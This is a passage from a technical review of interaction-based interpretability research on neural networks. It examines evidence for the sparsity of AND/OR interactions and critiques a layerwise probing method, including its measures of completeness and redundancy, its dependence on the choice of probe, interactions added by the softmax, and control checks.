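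With $p = 1$, for example, the third condition is that half the words preserve at least half the score on average. Ren and colleagues found values of $p$ between about 0.9 and 1.5 in three language models. Under these conditions, unless positive and negative effects cancel almost completely, the number of salient interactions of a given order grows roughly as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of variables. This is far slower than the growth in the number of possible groups.

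They then compared the theoretical limit with actual counts on ten variables, where 1,024 AND interactions are possible:

| Model | Salient interactions | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| Small network on tabular data | 54.4 | 229.1 |

The counts are well below the limit, but they vary a lot between inputs. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52.4, almost twice the average.

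The first condition excluded almost nothing in this test, because Ren and colleagues set $M$ to 9, which rules out only the interaction of all ten variables. The second condition is stronger, and it held for 84.5% to 89.9% of 1,000 text passages, depending on the model. Passages that violated it had more salient interactions on average (79.7 against 50.7 for LLaMA-7B), but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible. So the condition isn't necessary for sparsity, and the proof doesn't explain why those passages are sparse.

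Negation can easily violate the second condition. When the scores for "not very good" are converted to log-odds of "negative", their average is 0 with no words visible, −0.57 with one, −0.47 with two and 0.6 with all three. The average falls with one word visible because "good" by itself suggests "positive".

Ren and colleagues also list cases in which interactions are not sparse, including random noise in the scores, the sky made of blue patches, and a network that determines whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In the last case, every digit matters in combination with all the others. Ren and colleagues consider such tasks unusual, which seems fair for film reviews and photographs.

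Their proof covers only AND interactions. Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to AND and OR interactions together, provided that the average score rises with the number of visible variables and does so smoothly. They calculated the limit for 10,000 random sequences of average scores at each setting and reported its 95th percentile. This percentile describes what usually happens under these two conditions but does not rule out exceptions.

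Their measurements cover more networks than the earlier ones, including language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, out of about 2,000 for most models. They also reproduced the scores of all the masked versions from the 100 strongest interactions and a constant, with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

This is the best evidence for sparsity. A hundred effects could not reproduce 1,024 arbitrary numbers so closely, even if we could choose which effects to use. But the effects are calculated from the same scores they reproduce, so the fit measures how far the scores can be compressed, not how well interactions predict anything new. An $R^2$ of 0.997 also leaves a typical error of about 5% of the scores' standard deviation.

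Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation was designed to find sparse effects, so some sparsity is expected. Two of their group's other results suggest that the optimisation does not fully explain the sparsity. Zhang and colleagues collected the 100 interactions most often salient across photographs of people with glasses, each divided into nine parts of the face. These covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. For photographs of motorbikes, also divided into nine parts, the figure was 68.7%. Interactions that were mainly by-products of the optimisation would be unlikely to recur so often.

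The other result comes from *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tracked several networks from random weights onwards. At the start, the interactions were mostly of medium order, as noise would produce, because ten variables can form more groups of five than of any other size. Training gradually removed these and left mainly simple interactions. Medium-order interactions reappeared when the networks began to overfit. The same extraction method therefore gives different results for trained and untrained networks.

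Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of all these papers, so the evidence comes from one research group. The group also claims less than the word "faithful" suggests. It writes that interactions are only one possible way to represent what a network does, and that they are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the final output of trained networks. In their 2024 paper on layers, Cheng and colleagues counted salient interactions only for the final output, not for the probes, and found an average of 21.8 per MNIST image and 45.6 per CIFAR-10 image. They set the threshold at 5% of the largest effect in any of the images, which gives lower counts than a separate threshold for each image would. A probe on an early layer may respond to masked inputs far less smoothly than the finished network, and the conditions for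 sparsity may not hold for it.

The researcher can test this without running the network again, using the scores already collected. At each layer, averaging the scores by the number of visible variables shows whether they rise steadily as more variables become visible. The researcher can also calculate how closely the 100 strongest interactions reproduce the scores, then shuffle the scores among the masked versions and repeat the extraction. If the fit at an early layer is hardly better than the fit to shuffled scores, the interactions are not a useful summary of what the probe does there.

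## Comparing interactions from layer to layer

Running the calculation on every layer gives a list of interaction effects for each one. The network's output has a list too, because the same formulas work on its own log-odds without a probe. Cheng and colleagues use the output's list as the target and measure how much of it already appears in each layer's list, and how much of each layer's list is missing from the output's.

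### Putting the layers on one scale

Probes at different layers produce log-odds of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide every interaction at layer $l$ by that layer's average score range:

$$I^{(l)}(S) \leftarrow \frac{I^{(l)}(S)}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,|v^{(l)}(x_N) - v^{(l)}(x_\emptyset)|\,\right]}$$

If the average gap between the scores of complete and fully masked inputs is 4.0, an effect of 1.2 is divided by 4.0 to give 0.3. The same scaling applies to the network's output.

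Dividing effects by the layer's average range makes layers comparable, but it also hides how weak a probe is. Suppose the average range is 0.2 at an early layer and 6.0 at the output. An effect of 0.1 at the early layer and one of 3.0 at the output both become 0.5. But the first raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.52, while the second raises it to 0.95. Normalised effects describe what makes up a layer's score, but not how strongly the layer favours a label. Reporting the average range alongside them would show both.

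The comparison includes only salient interactions, those whose effect exceeds 5% of the layer's largest effect for the same input. An interaction can therefore be salient in one layer and not in another even when its effect stays the same. For example, an effect of 0.08 is salient in a layer whose largest effect is 1.0, but not in one whose largest effect is 2.0.

### Shared, forgotten and new strength

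For each group of variables $S$, Cheng and colleagues compare the effect at layer $l$ with the effect at the output, $L$. If the two have opposite signs, nothing is shared. Otherwise the shared effect is the smaller of the two:

$$I_{\text{shared}}(S) = \text{sign}\left(I^{(l)}(S)\right) \cdot \min\left(|I^{(l)}(S)|,\, |I^{(L)}(S)|\right)$$

Whatever the layer has beyond the shared effect is "forgotten", and whatever the output has beyond it is "new". Here are three invented interactions of the same order:

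| Interaction | Layer | Output | Shared | Forgotten | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Total strength | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The totals ignore signs, so B contributes 0.3 to the output's total. Two ratios follow from the last row:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{shared}}{\text{output total}} = \frac{0.8}{1.7} = 0.47 \qquad \text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{forgotten}}{\text{layer total}} = \frac{0.9}{1.7} = 0.53$$

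Completeness is the share of the output's interaction strength that the layer already has, and redundancy is the share of the layer's strength that the output lacks. They add up to 1 here only because the layer and the output have the same total strength. If the layer had a fourth interaction of strength 1.7 that was absent from the output, completeness would still be 0.47, but redundancy would rise to 0.76. Cheng and colleagues compute all these quantities separately for each order and for AND and OR interactions.

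The names "new" and "forgotten" can mislead. "New" strength at layer 3 is missing from layer 3 and appears somewhere between there and the output. "Forgotten" suggests that the network once used the interaction, which a probe alone cannot establish. The formulas also compare each layer with the output rather than with the adjacent layer. If completeness rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between two layers, the second may have gained 0.2, or gained 0.3 and lost 0.1. Applying the same formulas to adjacent layers would separate gains from losses.

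Cheng and colleagues state that shared and forgotten strength add up to the layer's total, and shared and new strength to the output's. With their published formulas, this is exact only if interactions below the threshold count as zero. Suppose a fourth interaction has an effect of 1.0 at the layer and 0.03 at the output, where the threshold is 0.04. The formula for shared strength leaves out the 0.03 because it covers only interactions that are salient in both places. The formula for forgotten strength still subtracts the 0.03 and gives 0.97, so the sum is 0.03 too low. Setting the output's effect to zero first gives a forgotten strength of 1.0, which makes the sum exact. The error per interaction is never larger than the threshold.

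A bigger problem is that completeness can be high by chance. Suppose a layer's effects are noise, with random signs and larger sizes than the output's effects. About half of the output's interactions would have a matching sign at that layer. Because the shared effect is the smaller of the two in size, each match would count in full, and completeness would be about 0.5. Redundancy would also be high, so a researcher should read the two ratios together.

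The split between AND and OR interactions can have the opposite effect and make identical layers look different. The earlier example of "not good" had two equally good splits of the same scores. If the optimisation settles on one split at a hidden layer and on the other at the output, the comparison looks like this:

| Effect | Layer | Output | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" by itself | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
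| "good" by itself | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "not" AND "good" | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" OR "good" | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total strength | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Over all four effects, completeness is 0.2 and redundancy is 0.8, although each version of the phrase has the same score at the layer as at the output. Some of the change that Cheng and colleagues measure between layers may therefore come from the split. Repeating the comparison with plain AND effects, which involve no split, would show how much of the change does not come from it.

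### What the layers of eight networks had in common

Cheng and colleagues applied these measures to eight combinations of network and dataset, with 30 to 100 inputs per dataset. They used the seven-layer fully connected network (MLP-7), VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and DistilBERT and BERT on SST-2.

The output has only about 21.8 salient interactions for an average digit and 45.6 for an average photograph. If so few interactions determine the output, the combined effect of all the layers is to move the features towards a small set of patterns.

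Simple interactions were stronger than complex ones, both at the hidden layers and at the output, even though fewer simple interactions are possible. Ten words form 45 pairs but 210 groups of four. Interactions of the four highest orders hardly occurred. Probes on early layers had fewer high-order interactions than probes on later layers, and interactions at deeper layers usually resembled the output's more closely.

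For most orders, completeness began to rise in the early layers, and the early and middle layers usually already had most of the output's interactions. Redundancy rose at first and then fell. Cheng and colleagues conclude that in most networks the early and middle layers learn the interactions needed for the output, along with many unneeded ones, and that the later layers mainly remove the unneeded ones. They plot completeness and redundancy as curves but give no values in the text.

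High-order interactions did not reach high completeness even in the later layers, and Cheng and colleagues describe the learning of the most complex ones as unstable. This may be partly because there are so few of them, since a few dozen interactions spread over ten or twelve orders leave very few at the high end. If an image has only one salient interaction of order six, a small change in it can move completeness most of the way from 0 to 1. A probe on the last hidden layer would help calibrate the measure. The network's own last layer is a linear classifier on the same features, so the probe's completeness should be close to 1 at every order. Any shortfall would come from the probe's training or from how the interactions were extracted.

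An appendix describes how the networks differ, and another adds MLP-7 on two tabular datasets, one of them from a census:

| Network and data | Interactions of the final output | Redundant interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Low and middle layers learn them | High layers drop them, mainly those of high order |
| DistilBERT and BERT on SST-2 | Usually missing in low layers, learned gradually in middle layers | Many in middle layers; high layers drop them, mainly those of high order |
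| MLP-7 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | Missing in low layers, learned gradually in middle and high layers | Few at any depth |
| MLP-7 on tabular data | Learned quickly | Few |
| MLP-7 and VGG-11 on MNIST | Learned quickly | Not described separately |

The claim that "most networks" follow the pattern of gathering and then removing interactions seems overstated. Of the ten combinations in the table, four clearly follow it, four clearly don't, and the written description isn't enough to classify the other two.

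The four networks that build up a surplus use three architectures, ResNet-20, DistilBERT and BERT, and all three have residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. MLP-7 and VGG-11 have no such connections. With residual connections, a pattern stays in the features until a later block cancels it, whereas an ordinary layer can lose a pattern by not passing it on. This might be why only the networks with residual connections build up a surplus. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and three architectures are too few to establish it. Training ResNet-20 with and without its residual connections would test it directly.

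### Whether different networks share an interaction

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether the interactions that later layers drop are worth keeping. They call an interaction generalisable if different networks trained for the same task have it. To measure this, they take the set $A$ of salient interactions of one order from a layer of one network, and the corresponding set $B$ from another network for the same input, and compute

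$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If one network has eight salient pairs, the other has ten, and six appear in both, the IoU is 6/12, or 0.5. IoU depends only on which interactions are salient, so a pair counts as shared even if it raises the score in one network and lowers it in the other.

The comparison covered MLP-7, VGG-11, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and DistilBERT, BERT and XLNet on SST-2. Low-order interactions usually had a higher IoU than high-order ones, and the same was true of OR interactions.

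Cheng and colleagues anticipated the objection that there might be fewer possible interactions of low order. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 45 groups of eight, so the number of possible groups can't explain why pairs have a higher IoU. But the number of *salient* interactions also matters. If each of two networks had 20 salient pairs and 2 salient groups of eight, all chosen at random, the networks would share about 9 of the pairs, for an IoU of 0.29, and almost none of the groups of eight, for an IoU of 0.02. Random sets would therefore produce the same decline with order, because complex interactions are rarely salient. The result would mean more if they had compared each IoU with the value for random sets of the same size.

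### Whether an interaction survives noise

The stability test adds slight random noise to an input many times and recomputes the interactions each time. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02. For images whose pixels range from 0 to 1, this is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels. Stability is the average over salient interactions and inputs of

$$\frac{|\text{mean of } I(S)|}{\text{standard deviation of } I(S)}$$

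where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the noisy copies. An interaction with a mean effect of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a stability of 10. One with a mean of 0.4 and the same standard deviation has a stability of 2.

Stability fell as the order rose, for both AND and OR interactions. Cheng and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the median ratio of noise to signal in an interaction's patches was about the same at every order, which suggests that the drop doesn't come from larger groups of patches bringing in more noise.

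That check does not account for how the interaction formula amplifies errors at higher orders. If the errors were independent, the noise in an interaction of order six would be four times as large as in a pair, and stability would be a quarter as high for the same mean effect. But masked versions of a noisy image contain the same noise wherever they show the same patches, so some errors cancel. Nobody has measured how much of the decline remains after allowing for this amplification. Stability is also lower for weaker interactions, and high-order interactions are usually weaker.

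Cheng and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the interactions that the later layers of ResNet-20 drop are unstable and generalise poorly. They infer this from the order of the dropped interactions, because they tested all salient interactions of each order at a single layer rather than the dropped ones themselves. A direct test would check whether the interactions found in a middle layer of one network but not in its output also appear in a second network.

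### Later work on order and generalisation

Five papers by Quanshi Zhang's group from 2025 and 2026 revisit the link between order and generalisation. They calculate interactions from the network's output, not from probes on hidden layers. Some mask the features of an early layer instead of the pixels, but they still calculate the score from the output. The results are therefore evidence about whether simple interactions generalise better, not about how interactions change between layers.

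The fact that two networks share an interaction is only indirect evidence that the interaction generalizes to new data. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared training and test data directly. They averaged each interaction's effect over training inputs and over test inputs, then took the smaller and the larger of the two averages. The similarity is the sum of the smaller averages across interactions divided by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions average 0.8 and 0.2 in training and 0.6 and 0.4 in testing, the similarity is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. In two VGG networks, ResNet-20 and a small BERT, similarity fell as the order of the interactions rose.

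The same paper found that when a network overfits, complex interactions with opposing effects appear for only a few inputs, which it calls confusing samples. Two networks with different parameters in their low layers usually had completely different confusing samples, even when their accuracy was similar. This helps explain why two networks rarely share a complex interaction for a given input.

Searching many test inputs for one interaction takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, propose training a second network on the test data. An interaction counts as generalisable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign in each. This is stricter than the IoU, which ignores signs. They also describe three phases of training. The network first loses noisy interactions and learns simple ones, then learns increasingly complex ones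 that generalise less well, and finally learns mostly interactions that do not generalise to new data.

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test by training a VGG-16 on each half of the training images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. In one network, more than 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, compared with only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Positive effects were more likely to generalise (42.7%) than negative ones (31.6%). After 8 of 256 passes through the data, the network had mostly first- and second-order interactions, and these already generalised well.

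Ten patches form 210 groups of six. If only a small fraction of these are salient, the same group would rarely be salient in both networks by chance, let alone with the same sign. The 32.75% of the effect that the networks share at order six therefore seems to reflect something real in the photographs, unless the researchers extracted the two networks' interactions jointly in a way that rewards agreement. Dropping every complex interaction as noise would discard this shared part too.

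Interactions that fail to generalise tend to be of middle order, while those that generalise weaken steadily as the order rises. In the 2025 paper that followed networks from random weights onwards, Cheng and colleagues added noise to the parameters of trained networks and, in a second experiment, made small adversarial changes to the inputs. Both changes produced mostly middle-order interactions, like those of an untrained network.

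The same paper describes these as general trends, which don't guarantee that any particular simple interaction generalises or that any particular middle-order interaction doesn't. The same caveat applies to the interactions that ResNet-20 drops on its way to the output, because the argument that they generalise poorly depends on their order.

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing dropped interactions directly, although they compare stages of training instead of layers. They fine-tuned language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions. They sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added, which resembles the division into forgotten, shared and new. Most removals happened in the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions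 were mostly of high order, and almost none occurred in a different language model. More than half of the preserved interactions, measured by strength, usually occurred in the other model too.

This supports the idea that training removes interactions that are peculiar to one network. It doesn't show whether later layers also remove them, but the test would be easy to apply to layers.

Their second sign of noise, positive and negative effects that cancel, transfers less well because negation always produces this kind of cancellation. They add up the effects of a set of interactions, divide the absolute value of the sum by the total strength, and interpret a ratio near zero as noise. In the earlier example of "not very good", the effects add up to −0.6 and have a total strength of 6.2, so the ratio is only 0.1. Yet the largest effect, −2.5, is the reversal of "good" by "not", which a sentiment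 classifier needs to get the phrase right.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines order differently, so its results are not directly comparable with the decline with order, although they seem to contradict it. Across many architectures and tasks, it finds stronger interactions at low and high orders than at middle orders. It measures interactions between two variables at a time, and "order" is the number of other variables that are visible. In "not very good", the interaction between "very" and "good" is 0.6 with "not" masked and 0.3 with "not" visible, so these would be its values at orders zero and one. An interaction that involves only two words would have the same value at every order, so high values at high orders don't require any complex AND interactions.

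None of these papers repeats the comparison of layers. He and colleagues cite the 2024 paper only for how to mask words. A limited search of papers published since October 2024 found no replication by another group and no reuse of the hidden-layer method, so the layerwise results still appear to rest on one paper.

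## Whether an interaction comes from the layer or from the probe

Cheng and colleagues attribute interactions to a layer, but they calculate them from the score of a probe, whose weights come from its own training and not from the network. If other weights that fit the data equally well would give different interactions, a layer's list of interactions partly describes the probe.

There are still good reasons to trust the list of interactions. Their effects add up to the probe's score on every masked version of the input, so the list leaves nothing out. A few dozen effects dominate the network's final output, which would be odd if interactions were an arbitrary way to divide up a score. Neighbouring layers usually have similar interactions, even though each layer has its own probe and the probes aren't trained to agree. A linear probe is also one of the simplest classifiers, so it can compute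 little itself.

A later experiment by the same group suggests that low layers shape a network's interactions. In a 2025 study of confusing samples, Zhang and colleagues copied the first layers of a trained network into two others, then trained the remaining layers of each on a separate set of 1,000 photographs. The same test images tended to produce complex interactions in both networks, even when only the first layer was copied. But the researchers measured the interactions at the output, so the result does not show that a probe on a low layer would find the right ones.

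### What the network fixes and what the probe chooses

For a probe with two labels, the definitions show exactly how the layer and the probe contribute. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $w \cdot f(x_T) + b$, with the sign flipped for one of the labels. Putting this into the AND formula gives

$$I(S) = w \cdot \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T) \; + \; b \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}$$

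If $S$ contains at least one variable, it has as many subsets with a plus sign as with a minus sign, so the constant cancels. What remains is

$$I(S) = w \cdot I_f(S)$$

The vector $I_f(S)$ has one entry per feature, equal to the interaction of $S$ when that feature alone is the score. Cheng and colleagues do not state this equation, but it follows from their definitions. It relies on linearity, which Li and Zhang list among their axioms. Linearity means that if one score is the sum of two others, its interactions are the sums of theirs. The equation holds for the plain AND formula, and a similar one holds for the plain OR formula. The noise correction and the split between AND and OR add further terms, which are found by optimisation for each set of scores.

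The frozen network fixes the vector $I_f(S)$, and training the probe sets the direction $w$. If no feature responds to a combination of words, the vector is zero, and no choice of weights can produce that interaction in a two-label probe. This partly supports Cheng and colleagues.

The probe can still make an interaction larger or smaller, or reverse its sign. BERT's layers have 768 features, so for a single sentence, some choice of probe weights would produce any desired interactions for up to 768 groups of words, as long as the groups' vectors are linearly independent. Training rules out most of those weights, but only based on how they perform on complete inputs.

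### Two probes with the same scores and different interactions

Suppose an input has two variables, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked. A layer computes two features, $f_1 = ab$ and $f_2 = (a+b)/2$. The training set contains only the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0), with different labels. Both features are 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so a probe with weights (1, 0) gives each training example the same score as a probe with weights (0, 1).

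Their interactions for the input (1, 1) are different:

| Weights | Effect of a | Effect of b | Interaction of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A researcher using the first probe would conclude that the layer detects the combination of $a$ and $b$, while one using the second would conclude that it only adds them up. The two probes have the same accuracy, loss and difference between the scores of the complete and the fully masked input, so dividing by that difference does not resolve the disagreement. They give different results only on partly masked inputs such as (1, 0), where the first probe's weighted sum is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

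An L2 penalty selects the third row. The training loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, and for a given sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when the weights are equal. The result is repeatable, but the even mixture depends on the size of the features. If the layer computed $3ab$ instead of $ab$, a weight one third as large would have the same effect on the score. At the same overall score, the penalty would then choose weights of 0.3 and 0.1, which give an interaction of 0.9 and single effects of 0.05. The network's output could still be the same, because the next layer could divide the feature by three.

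Without a penalty, the final weights depend on the starting weights. The two features are equal on every training example, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Suppose one run starts at (0.3, −0.1) and another at (−0.1, 0.3), and both stop when the weights add up to 1. The first run ends at (0.7, 0.3), with an interaction of 0.7, and the second ends at (0.3, 0.7), with an interaction of 0.3. Longer training would make this difference smaller relative to the weights.

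### How much the weights vary in practice

Real training sets are far larger than two examples and leave the weights less freedom. How much freedom remains seems to depend on the network and the task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes on two language models, each trained five times on overlapping parts of the data. The cosine between two versions' weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the least similar pair among the five versions, the median cosine was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. The difference between the average features of the two classes, which needs no trained classifier, was much steadier, with a median cosine of 0.99.

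If two weight vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.82, their difference is 0.6 times that length. By the equation above, the two probes' values for an interaction can differ by up to 60% of the largest value that weights of that length could give it. Most interactions would differ by less, because their vectors would not line up with the difference between the weight vectors.

A probe can be accurate even if its direction changes across random seeds. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on one layer of a maze-solving network were 77.8% to 84.9% accurate but had unstable directions. Only four kinds of probe on that layer, including those for walls and for the optimal path, counted as stable, with cosines of 0.47 to 0.79 between seeds.

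*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. In a network that recognises individual animals, two common kinds of linear classifier found nearly the same directions. Varying the strength of the L2 penalty changed the AUROC on held-out data by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. But this AUROC result shows only that the probes separate the classes about equally well, which is also true of the two probes in the example above.

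Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out where the penalty makes the most difference. They studied probes that predict a number by least squares, and described the features by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. The weight along one such direction is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the features along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the features along it, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Take one direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the direction that barely varies dominates the probe. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, they are 0.24 and 0.01.

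In a small transformer, Emneby and colleagues found that the unpenalised probe predicted its target with an error of 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for the penalised probe. But the features varied hundreds of millions of times less along the unpenalised probe's directions.

Masking could make such directions important, because a direction that hardly varies across complete reviews may vary a lot once placeholders replace half the words. If masking moves the features by 0.5 along the second direction, the unpenalised probe's score changes by 5 and the penalised probe's by 0.005. The unpenalised probe would then produce large interactions that come mostly from the unnatural inputs.

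Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers, so the formula does not apply exactly to their probes. Their training may also have avoided the worst of the problem. Gradient descent changes weights slowly along directions in which the features barely vary, so stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty. They do not report when they stopped training, so the strength of that effect is unknown.

### Interactions that the softmax adds

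A probe with three or more labels can add interactions that none of the features contain. Let $z_k$ be the probe's weighted sum for label $k$, called a logit. The log-odds of the correct label $y$ are

$$v = z_y - \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k}$$

With two labels, the sum has only one term, so the log-odds are a difference of logits. With more labels, the log-odds include the logarithm of a sum, which is not linear.

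Suppose a photograph shows an aeroplane and the other possible labels are "bird" and "ship". One patch raises the logit of "bird" by 1, another raises the logit of "ship" by 1, and the logit of "aeroplane" is always 0.

| Patches kept | Logit of "bird" | Logit of "ship" | Log-odds of "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| First | 1 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | −1.31 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −1.69 |

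The interaction of the two patches is −1.69 + 1.31 + 1.31 − 0.69 = 0.24. No logit depends on the combination of the patches, so the whole interaction comes from the softmax. Once "bird" is a stronger competitor, a second competitor lowers the log-odds by less. Each patch alone lowers the log-odds by 0.62, so the interaction is 39% as large as the largest effect, far above the usual 5% threshold.

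The full method would not remove this interaction. Minimising the total absolute effect would turn it into an OR interaction of −0.24, with single effects of −0.38, because that lowers the total from 1.48 to 1. Dividing by the score range does not remove it either, and its size relative to the single effects depends on the size of the weights. If each patch raised its logit by 4 instead of 1, the plain AND interaction would be 80% as large as the single effects.

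This reasoning applies to six of the eight main combinations of network and dataset that Cheng and colleagues studied, because those six used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten labels each. The other two were language models with two labels. The network's output goes through the same softmax, so its interactions also include this kind of effect. An early layer and the output can therefore appear to share an interaction between two patches even when neither has a logit that combines them.

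The first convolution of ResNet-20 offers a clean test because each feature there depends only on a window of 3 × 3 pixels. Cheng and colleagues mask photographs in patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so no window can overlap two patches that do not touch, and $I_f(S)$ is zero for every group that contains such a pair. If the plain AND formula gives such a group a nonzero interaction in a probe's log-odds, the softmax must have produced it.

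A simple remedy is to use the correct label's logit minus one competitor's as the score. This difference is linear in the features, so the equation $I(S) = w \cdot I_f(S)$ holds again. Chen and colleagues used a similar score for handwritten digits, the logit of the digit 3. For a probe, the difference is safer than a single logit, because adding the same weights to every label changes each logit's interactions but leaves the probabilities and the difference unchanged.

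### What matching and sparsity leave open

Matching holds for any scores, including those of a probe with random weights, so it cannot show that the probe's score reflects what the layer contributes to the network. Li and Zhang call interactions faithful if they reproduce the score on every masked input, and the interactions of a random probe meet that definition too. Chen and colleagues ask for more, and write that matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee". Their concern was the ambiguous split between AND and OR interactions. The choice of probe adds another ambiguity, which does not arise when the score comes directly from the network's output.

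Sparsity also does not show whether an interaction comes from the layer or from the probe. In the example with $ab$ and $(a+b)/2$, one probe has a single effect and the other has two, so both lists are short. The layer may also combine many variables even when the list is short. An interaction $w \cdot I_f(S)$ can be near zero because the features hardly respond to the combination, or because they respond in a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe's weights. The researcher can distinguish these cases by calculating the length of $I_f(S)$, which requires no probe. If the vector is long and the interaction is small, the layer contains a combination that hardly affects the probe's output.

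### Why adjacent layers agree

Of the arguments for the method, the similarity of adjacent layers is the most relevant, because it compares probes with separately trained weights.

But the probes share almost everything else. They learn the same labels from the same images, so they can all pick up the same shortcuts. The researcher also masks the same inputs with the same baseline values. Matching creates some similarity too, because if two probes give an input the same normalised score range, the effects in each list must add up to the same total.

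*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that a probe may be accurate at one layer because residual connections have preserved information from many layers earlier. Similar interactions in adjacent layers of BERT or ResNet-20 may likewise come from a pattern that both layers only pass on, in which case the similarity is real but does not show that either layer formed the pattern.

Two probes can give identical results and both be misleading. Suppose the next layer leaves $ab$ and $(a+b)/2$ unchanged, and the network's output depends only on $ab$. Penalised probes on both layers would assign half of the score to the single variables. If the next layer instead tripled $ab$, the interaction's share of the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, although the layer had not combined anything new.

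The similarity between adjacent layers suggests that the interactions are more than accidents of separate training runs, but it is weak evidence that they come from the layers. The evidence would be stronger if the probes were trained on separate halves of the training data. Another useful test would compare adjacent layers of one network with layers of two different networks trained on the same data. If the layers from different networks were about as similar, the shared labels and images would be enough to explain the similarity between adjacent layers. Cheng and colleagues measured the overlap between different networks but do not report the same measure for adjacent layers.

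### Checks for extracted interactions

Cheng and colleagues report one sensitivity test of the extraction, which varies the limit on the noise correction but not the probe. They do not report any of the following checks.

The researcher trains several probes per layer, with different starting weights, different subsets of the data and at least three strengths of L2 penalty, and keeps the interactions that remain salient with the same sign across the probes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that Adam led to significantly different weights on separable data, which is a reason to vary the optimiser too.

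This takes little computation for a two-label probe. A ten-word sentence has 1,023 non-empty groups, so with BERT's 768 features, the vectors $I_f(S)$ contain about 786,000 numbers. Once the researcher has stored them, computing the plain AND effects of each new probe takes only weighted sums. Interactions that change with the seed are unreliable, but an interaction can be wrong even if it stays the same. In the two-feature example, the penalty gives the same even mixture with every seed, whichever feature the network uses.

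In a shuffled-label check, the researcher trains a probe on randomly shuffled labels and extracts its interactions for the same inputs. Unlike a control task, this check does not depend on accuracy, so it also works for whole reviews. If the shuffled probe has as many complex interactions as the real one, their number reflects the layer's features in general and is weak evidence about sentiment.

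Cheng and colleagues found that probes on later layers have more high-order interactions than probes on early ones. If probes trained on shuffled labels showed the same rise, it would be a fact about the network that holds for many choices of $w$, but there would be less support for the claim that these interactions serve the classification task. The comparison should also include the raw score ranges. A probe that learned almost nothing from shuffled labels has tiny weights, and dividing by its tiny score range can make its interactions look as strong as those of the real probe.

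Another control keeps the real labels but uses an untrained copy of the network, with **random weights**. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Adebayo and colleagues randomised both networks and labels in 2018 to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a classifier. Many aspects of the maps did not change, so plausible-looking maps could not be trusted to explain the trained network.

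*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that comparing probe results with those from random networks eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes. An untrained network can look meaningful, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests this may be because it preserves sparse structure already in its inputs. Interactions could be sparse for the same reason, since a photograph, for example, has structure before any network processes it.

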